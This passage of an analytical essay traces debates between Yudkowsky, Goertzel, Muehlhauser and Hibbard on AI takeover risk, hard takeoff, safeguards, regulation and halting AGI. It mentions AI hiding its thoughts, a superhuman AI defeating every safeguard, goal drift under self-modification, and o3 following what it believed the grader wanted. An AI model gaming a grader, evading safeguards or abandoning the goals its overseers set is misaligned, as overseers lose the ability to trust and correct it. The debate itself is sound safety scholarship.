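| Does it need people? | Yes, it has to work within the human economy | No, it has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, they can pull the plug | No, the first version has to be right |

He added that designers should assume their AI could hide its thoughts, that its hardware would make errors, and that they themselves had made basic philosophical mistakes. He wanted a design that would let people look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin."

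This is good advice for a designer, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a disaster is. An engineer can design a bridge to carry tanks without expecting any, but a council would need some reason to expect tanks before closing a footbridge that couldn't carry them. If six cautious assumptions each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be less than 2%. Besides urging caution, Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he argued that enormous stakes justify attention to unlikely cases. But if humanity might need AI to survive other technologies, as he and Goertzel both believed, the stakes of not building it are also enormous.

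### Rivals with more money

Yudkowsky expected the smartest researchers to lead the field as long as computing power was scarce. With enough computing power, he thought, directed evolution could match or beat intelligent design, and an evolutionary project with far more money and hardware might win despite weaker ideas. Friendliness would also become a burden, because evolution is fast but a programmer still has to supply the moral content, so a project that skipped this work would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

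The arithmetic supports him. If each project has an independent 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% with ten projects and less than 1% with a hundred.

The leading models came from training neural networks rather than from breeding programs, so he was wrong about the method, but his worry about money doesn't depend on the method. That worry is also a problem for the later argument that a responsible builder should stop. A rich project can continue after a small one stops, so stopping makes people safer only if everyone does it.

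### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel wrote about OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, which the Singularity Institute had helped fund two years earlier. In the comments, many readers influenced by the Institute said that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which the futurist institute IEET also published.

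Ben Goertzel used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He accepted that AGI could do so in the worst case, but he had found no clear argument that it probably would. He therefore assembled one from four premises and answered each.

Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. He thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. He later added that nobody picks minds at random, since people will build AIs to serve at least some humans and will start them off with some version of human values. This is a fair reply to arguments based on random minds, but good intentions don't ensure that the builders' choices favor the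 right goals. The people who trained OpenAI's o3 did not pick a mind at random either, yet later versions of it increasingly followed what they believed the grader wanted.

Human values are fragile, so an AI that gets them slightly wrong will soon have little respect for them. Goertzel thought values were fairly robust, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. But all that change and variety arose in human brains, which share most of their emotional machinery, so it is weak evidence about a mind without that machinery.

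A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. Goertzel thought one was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual.

**A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.** He had no strong sense of the odds, but suspected they depended on features of AGI that people would discover by experimenting with early versions.

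Goertzel mainly objected that showing something scary to be possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, since he expected any general intelligence that ran on realistic computers to be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, people who waited for a proof would never build AGI, and others would go on dying of diseases it might cure and facing dangers it might help them avoid. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs than about the AGIs themselves.

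His alternative was to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

Researchers have since followed part of this plan by testing what reward and moral teaching do to language models, and their results are more informative than anything either side had in 2010. But the plan also needs enough time between a revealing experiment and a dangerous AI, and Goertzel now expects less of it. In 2000 he expected the climb from human-level to superhuman intelligence to take years. In the interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he expects a massive increase in intelligence within six to twelve months of human-level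 AGI. He thought it would take that long, rather than a week, only if the AGI was cautious about altering itself. Researchers would therefore have to do most of the studying before anyone reached human level, on systems that might not behave like their successors.

### What AIs might want and what they probably will

Goertzel defended his position against Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser began with points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. They soon disagreed about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

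In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel asked why anyone should care what was possible in principle. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the real world a mind's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal. Muehlhauser asked why it would judge its own goal stupid and replace it, when keeping the goal would help it achieve that goal. Goertzel replied that a superhuman mind might not optimize anything in a sense humans would recognize, much as a dog would misunderstand people if it saw them only as creatures that eat and mate.

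This is a reason to doubt Muehlhauser's forecast, but not a reason to expect benevolence. If people understand a superintelligence as poorly as dogs understand people, Goertzel can't know that it would find pi idiotic. A reader of the dialogue also pointed out that some humans happily devote their lives to pi.

Goertzel's criticism of Bostrom's other thesis is stronger. Bostrom argued that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, would help with a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel objected that a wide range of possible agents need not include the ones people build. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he asked whether "wide" meant 90% of agents or 0.01%, and said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

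In the review, Goertzel narrowed the dispute by accepting the first four of six claims he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of these four was that an AGI with human-friendly goals that can freely modify itself will probably stop pursuing them eventually. He partly accepted that it would end up with goals that had little in common with human values. He mostly rejected only the last claim, that this would quite likely mean the end of the human race. He suggested that a far superior intelligence might go somewhere humans can't detect and leave them alone, and that people could no more predict this than ants could predict what a human settlement would do to their colonies.

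Goertzel was right that uncertainty doesn't justify assigning extinction a high probability, but it doesn't justify a low one either. The argument for stopping AGI development also doesn't require extinction to be the most likely outcome, only that the risk of building AGI be greater than the risk of waiting. In 2015 Goertzel acknowledged part of this point. He said that whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300 mattered a great deal to him personally, because he hoped to benefit from it, but that it might matter little to humanity as a whole. He then questioned whether the delay would matter so little, because people might need AGI's help to survive the next century.

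### Who has to prove what

Near the end of their dialogue, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the Institute's intuitions were much stronger than its arguments, and that the same was true of his own. He strongly felt that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally defend only the claim that this seemed plausible.

He then observed that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough for someone to start a project, whereas banning another person's project takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. That describes politics fairly well, but it is a poor moral rule for a project that could kill people who never agreed to it. Democracies already put the burden of proof on the makers of some dangerous products. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling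 it.

Yudkowsky denied that his side demanded certainty. He wrote in an online discussion that Friendly AI was not about perfect safety, and that its methods were meant to avoid designs in which each self-modification carries its own independent chance of corrupting the goal. Even if that chance is one in a billion, a billion modifications give about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

He also distrusted anyone satisfied with a plan that seemed 40% likely to work, because he thought they would stop analyzing it before they found the flaw that made its real chance of success zero.

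This answers the charge of perfectionism, since a method can remove one source of failure and leave others. But the argument still depends on the AI rewriting itself an enormous number of times before anyone can correct it. Another participant replied that this assumption was the real disagreement, because if the first AGIs stayed below superhuman level for a while, people might control them with imperfect methods while others finished a better design.

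Others in the discussion suggested combining several imperfect safeguards, so that an AI would have to defeat all of them. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, provided that the builders abandoned their whole approach if one went off. He thought it would be suicidal to repair the fault and carry on as if the AI were safe. One participant warned that a superhuman AI might find a single weakness that let it defeat every safeguard at once.

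### Regulation

Hibbard wanted governments to make the decision rather than leave it to each builder's conscience. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), posted to SL4 on 26 May, he described three policies: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it with regulation. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI could bring. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 100%, because wealthy institutions had selfish reasons to cut corners.

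Hibbard's plan put the burden of proof on the designers, who would have to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe. He answered the objection that government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs by saying that many were very smart, such as those who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He argued that rogue projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff, and a government project could outspend them. The US federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, and he could imagine a safe-AI program with a budget on that scale once machines began to frighten voters. He admitted that countries without regulation were a "disturbing problem", and hoped that the world would be more cooperative by then.

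Hibbard did not want regulation to start immediately, because he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that rules would do more harm than good before a breakthrough. He also expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, but he acknowledged that his inspectors would arrive too late in a hard takeoff.

The Institute had already published its case against regulation in CFAI. Yudkowsky expected a legislature or committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, which would be rules an AI supposedly could not override, like Asimov's laws. He thought lawmakers would see his own safeguards, such as an AI's ability to correct its goals, as loopholes. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and even then the board's rules would bind the better projects too. He compared a Friendliness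 law to a law requiring programmers to write well-organized code, because people who didn't understand the idea would produce code that only looked well organized.

His worry about bad rules was reasonable, especially when hardly anyone had studied the subject. But his argument depended on the smartest researchers having the most advanced projects, and the same book warns that money and hardware might put worse researchers in front, in which case a review board would be useful. He also objected that no law could both be enforceable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. But Hibbard claimed only that regulation was better than the alternatives, not that it would guarantee a Friendly AI.

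Yudkowsky was even more critical of "relinquishment", the proposal to give up a dangerous technology altogether. He called it "implausible to the point of impossibility". He argued that if the law-abiding countries stopped, cheaper computers would still bring AI within reach of other countries, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He challenged the proposal's supporters to begin by getting the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have little or no civilian use.

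### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky now supports a worldwide halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current technology. They say engineers grow modern AIs rather than craft them, because training produces behavior that no one specified. This develops Yudkowsky's 2006 complaint about unreadable neural networks.

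The book also returns to evolution. According to a critical review, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, its core argument is that evolution selected humans for having many children, but greater intelligence gave people options, such as birth control, that let them ignore this. Early attempts to control an AI may similarly stop working once it is clever enough to have new options.

This analogy supports the claim that a growing intelligence can depart from the purpose of the process that made it. It doesn't show that AIs will kill everyone, and training differs from evolution in important ways because trainers can look ahead, examine the network and change what it is taught. The analogy is therefore better evidence against trusting training than for the certainty expressed in the title.

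Goertzel replied in October 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but called the leap from that to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". He thought the book treated intelligence as pure optimization and ignored the effects of bodies, experience and relationships. He argued that mammals are generally both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people can already influence the values of language models through training.

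The comparison with mammals is weak evidence, because mammals evolved to care for their young and an AI has no such history. Anthropic's experiments with moral advice showed that training influences what models do, but influence is much less than the reliable control Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would require.

Goertzel also accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that their claim concerns superintelligence built with anything like current technology, which doesn't rule out a different method. Goertzel doubts that language models will become AGI, and his team is building a different architecture, Hyperon, that he hopes will be capable of self-understanding and moral reflection. He claims that this makes good outcomes more likely, not that it guarantees safety.

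He fears that a campaign against AGI would drive the work underground or give control of it to a small elite, and he considers a halt "next to impossible by this point". Yudkowsky made much the same argument against relinquishment in 2001. Part of that argument has weakened, because the leading models have come from large companies with expensive computers, which governments can find, and not from individual hackers. An effective halt would still need rival governments to cooperate and to keep enforcing it as computers improve.

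Goertzel's preferred safeguard is decentralization, with thousands or millions of people helping to build and govern AGI so that no narrow group sets its goals. This would make it harder for one owner to misuse the technology, but it would also increase the number of people who could make a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky worried about this danger when he compared ten projects with a hundred.

In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel declined to estimate the chance of catastrophe, saying nobody had a rational way to do it, and jokingly offered "π percent". Shapira then asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's research. Goertzel said he would, because he thought his own group would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government even if everyone worked twice as fast.
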